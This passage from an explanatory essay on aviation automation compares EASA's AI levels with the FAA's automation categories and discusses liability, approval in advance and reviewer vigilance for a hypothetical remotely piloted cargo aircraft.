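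Remote oversight depends on the alert. If the monitor misses a fault, even a skilled person has no reason to look. The person also needs enough time to respond after the alert. The cargo aircraft's pilot may not have that time near the town and cannot have it inside the radio gap.

Delegated oversight closely resembles run-time assurance, which uses a monitor and a fallback controller. It could work inside the gap. But a human watching an aircraft may notice smoke, a crowd or an odd sound that nobody listed as a trigger.

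Article 14 of the AI Act also presents a legal difficulty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, interprets it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. On that reading, remote oversight can comply, but an independent system cannot fully replace a person. The blog post reports that EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14. EASA has some leeway because the article applies to aircraft makers only through aviation rules, but approving limits before take-off does not give a person the ability to override a decision in flight.

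Under the draft, EASA could also lower an AI function's required assurance level by one step if the function makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. According to the blog post, a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. This provision could affect how regulators approve fallback functions. Garmin made a similar argument for Emergency Autoland, but the argument is much weaker for an AI function that only saves fuel, since the flight could go ahead without it.

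In September 2026, EASA still presented both documents to Asia-Pacific authorities as proposals. It suggested that regulators ask, among other questions, who "remains responsible for the decision or action" under advanced automation.

### How the FAA divides responsibility

The FAA starts from the task. Its framework treats "autonomous aircraft" as too broad a term for setting requirements, because an aircraft may automate one task fully and another only partly. It sorts automated tasks into four categories according to what the pilot has to do and can do:

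| FAA category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot watch it? | Can the pilot perform the task? | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the pilot | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes | 3A |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | 3B |

The FAA's categories match EASA's levels only roughly. At Level 3A, the human intervenes after an alert, while in the FAA's alternative category, the pilot performs the task in conditions that the automation can't handle. EASA's levels also apply only to AI, whereas the FAA's categories cover any automation.

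The second difference matters for the cargo aircraft. Its planners withdraw the AI function's authority at the edge of the radio gap so that the function does not operate at Level 3, the highest EASA level. But a conventional autopilot still navigates for about six minutes while the pilot cannot. Read literally, the FAA framework puts navigation inside the gap in its highest category, autonomous, although no AI is involved. The planners can avoid that category only by restoring the link or choosing another route.

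Under the FAA's standard for autonomous tasks, the automation must reliably identify and carry out appropriate behaviour for "all possible operational conditions", since nobody can intervene. No list of nine failures can meet that standard literally. A more practical reading is that the aircraft needs an approved response for every condition inside its operating boundary and another for leaving the boundary. According to the framework, aircraft sometimes meet conditions outside the scope of their original approval, and pilots have to manage them with whatever means they have. The FAA says this becomes difficult or impossible for the pilot when a task is autonomous.

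The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over work that people used to do. AI may have some control over flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". Its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility to somebody else.

The regulators also differ on terminology. EASA (2024) uses "human-AI teaming" for some Level 2 systems, while the FAA advises against both "teaming" and "assistant". The FAA worries that people who treat a program as a colleague will misjudge its failures and lose track of who is responsible. The wording matters for handbacks because a pilot who thinks of the AI function as a teammate may expect it to notice their confusion, which the cargo aircraft's function cannot do.

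The FAA's categories are easier to use when writing a safe-state definition, because the definition is already organised by phase and task. Planners can check each row of the table to see whether anybody can take over. EASA's levels are less precise about individual tasks, but the work behind them deals more directly with what human oversight has to achieve.

### When an approved response causes harm

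Suppose the cargo aircraft's engine stops. The aircraft glides to the mown field, as approved, and injures somebody at a village fair. It did what the definition required. That explains the accident, but who should answer for it depends on why the field was still on the list.

| What happened | Who should answer first | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers had announced the fair, but nobody checked | The operator and the people who released the flight | Date and source of the last site check |
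| The remote pilot learned of the fair in flight and did not exclude the field | The remote pilot, if the link and the workload allowed it | Messages, link status and the pilot's other tasks |
| The operator removed the field, but the aircraft accepted an old list | The manufacturer or the operator, depending on whose check failed | Version numbers and fingerprints |
| The aircraft was aiming for another site but fell short | The manufacturer, if the approved glide figures were wrong | Flight data and loading records |
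| People gathered there without notice, after the last possible check | Perhaps nobody was at fault | Evidence that the checks met the agreed standard |

Several parties may share responsibility. An authority that approved monthly site checks would also face questions, as Switzerland's aviation office did after it overlooked the weakness in Matternet's parachute line. The AI function does not appear in the middle column. If it had proposed the route past the field, investigators would have to ask who designed the function, who approved its use and who accepted the proposal.

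Compensation can follow different rules from blame. In many countries, an aircraft's operator has to compensate people harmed on the ground even if it was not at fault. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, count software as a product and let an injured person claim from its maker without proving negligence. The person still has to show that the product was defective, which may be hard when the evidence lies inside a learned model. A separate AI Liability Directive would have changed court procedure to address such evidence problems, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* recounts.

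According to the paper, if anything settles whether a human fallback is real before the Act's postponed duties apply in late 2027, it will be contracts. The cargo operator's contract with the manufacturer should therefore state who supplies and who verifies each figure in the definition. The contract can determine which company ultimately pays, but it does not release the operator from its duties to the regulator. It also should not make the remote pilot responsible for a six-minute period in which the pilot cannot act. As in the dispute over the Autoland crew, it is hard to justify blaming someone who lacked the information or means to prevent the harm.

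### Whether approval in advance works

One reason to decide beforehand is that there is more time. The remote pilot near the town may have 28 seconds to decide. Before take-off, the people who release the flight can spend an hour checking a doubtful landing site, telephone the farmer or refuse the flight, and refusing usually causes only a delay. A signature also records who accepted which risk, which is harder to establish if several people make decisions under pressure by radio.

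One objection is that an approver may be blamed for something nobody foresaw. After an accident, a gap in the definition looks obvious, and investigators and newspapers can see who signed it. Blame becomes more likely as pilots lose the means to intervene, because nobody else is near the decision.

Expiry conditions partly address this objection. For example, the approver accepts the responses for winds up to 10 m/s and for landing sites checked that day. If the wind exceeds the limit, the aircraft takes the shortest approved way to an endpoint. The approver has then promised that this exit is the best available, not that the original plan is still safe.

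But approvers could write so many conditions that their approval rarely applies. Suppose a definition has ten independent assumptions and each holds on 98 per cent of flights. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

Nearly one flight in five would then leave the approved conditions. Approvers should therefore answer for the response to expiry as well as for the original plan, and the operator should count how often each condition fails. If a condition fails every week, its failure is part of ordinary flying, and the definition has to cover it.

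If the reason for a decision is recorded, investigators can judge after an accident whether it was a sensible basis for the decision, instead of judging only by the outcome. An entry such as "Mown field kept: farmer confirmed at 08:10 that it is empty until 14:00" takes a few seconds to write. People may write less if they expect the record to be used against them. The EU's law on reporting aviation incidents follows a principle called "just culture", which protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. An operator needs a similar policy if it wants staff to record their real reasons.

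Routine is probably the greater threat. Suppose an approver reviews 20 definitions a day and spends two minutes on each, which leaves ten seconds per row for a 12-row table. In a year of 250 working days, the approver signs 5,000 definitions. If one in 1,000 contains a serious error, only five do, and somebody who finds nothing for months will tend to look less carefully.

Automatic checks can make this worse as well as better. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made while using the AI. The figure doesn't show how many errors the AI prevented, and the study didn't test flight approval, but an approver who sees 12 green marks beside 12 rows faces the same temptation. A second person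 doesn't necessarily help, since the pilot and the observer reportedly both checked the waypoints that sent the Vapor 55 helicopter out to sea.

The operator can shorten the review and test whether approvers catch errors. Software can compare the definition with the last one flown and show the approver only the values that changed, such as a new closure or a higher fuel load. About once a week, it can also plant a known error in a definition, such as marking a closed landing site as open, and block that file from reaching an aircraft. If the approver misses five of 50 planted errors in a year, they may also miss roughly one in ten real errors of the same kind. Without such a test, the operator can't tell whether 5,000 approvals with no refusals reflect excellent planning or a failure to review the definitions.

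Whether the review is genuine also affects which tools planners may use. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that proposes landing sites could meet this condition if a person checks every site. If that person accepts the sites without checking them, the operator is relying on unchecked sites from an unqualified tool.

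Each party should therefore sign only for what it has the time and knowledge to examine. The manufacturer can sign for the fallback controller and its performance figures, the operator's safety manager for the procedures and buffers, and the dispatcher and remote pilot for that day's fuel, weather and sites. The aircraft accepts the file only if it has all the signatures. A dispatcher who confirmed at 08:10 that a field was empty would answer for that check, but not for a glide ratio somebody else measured two years earlier.
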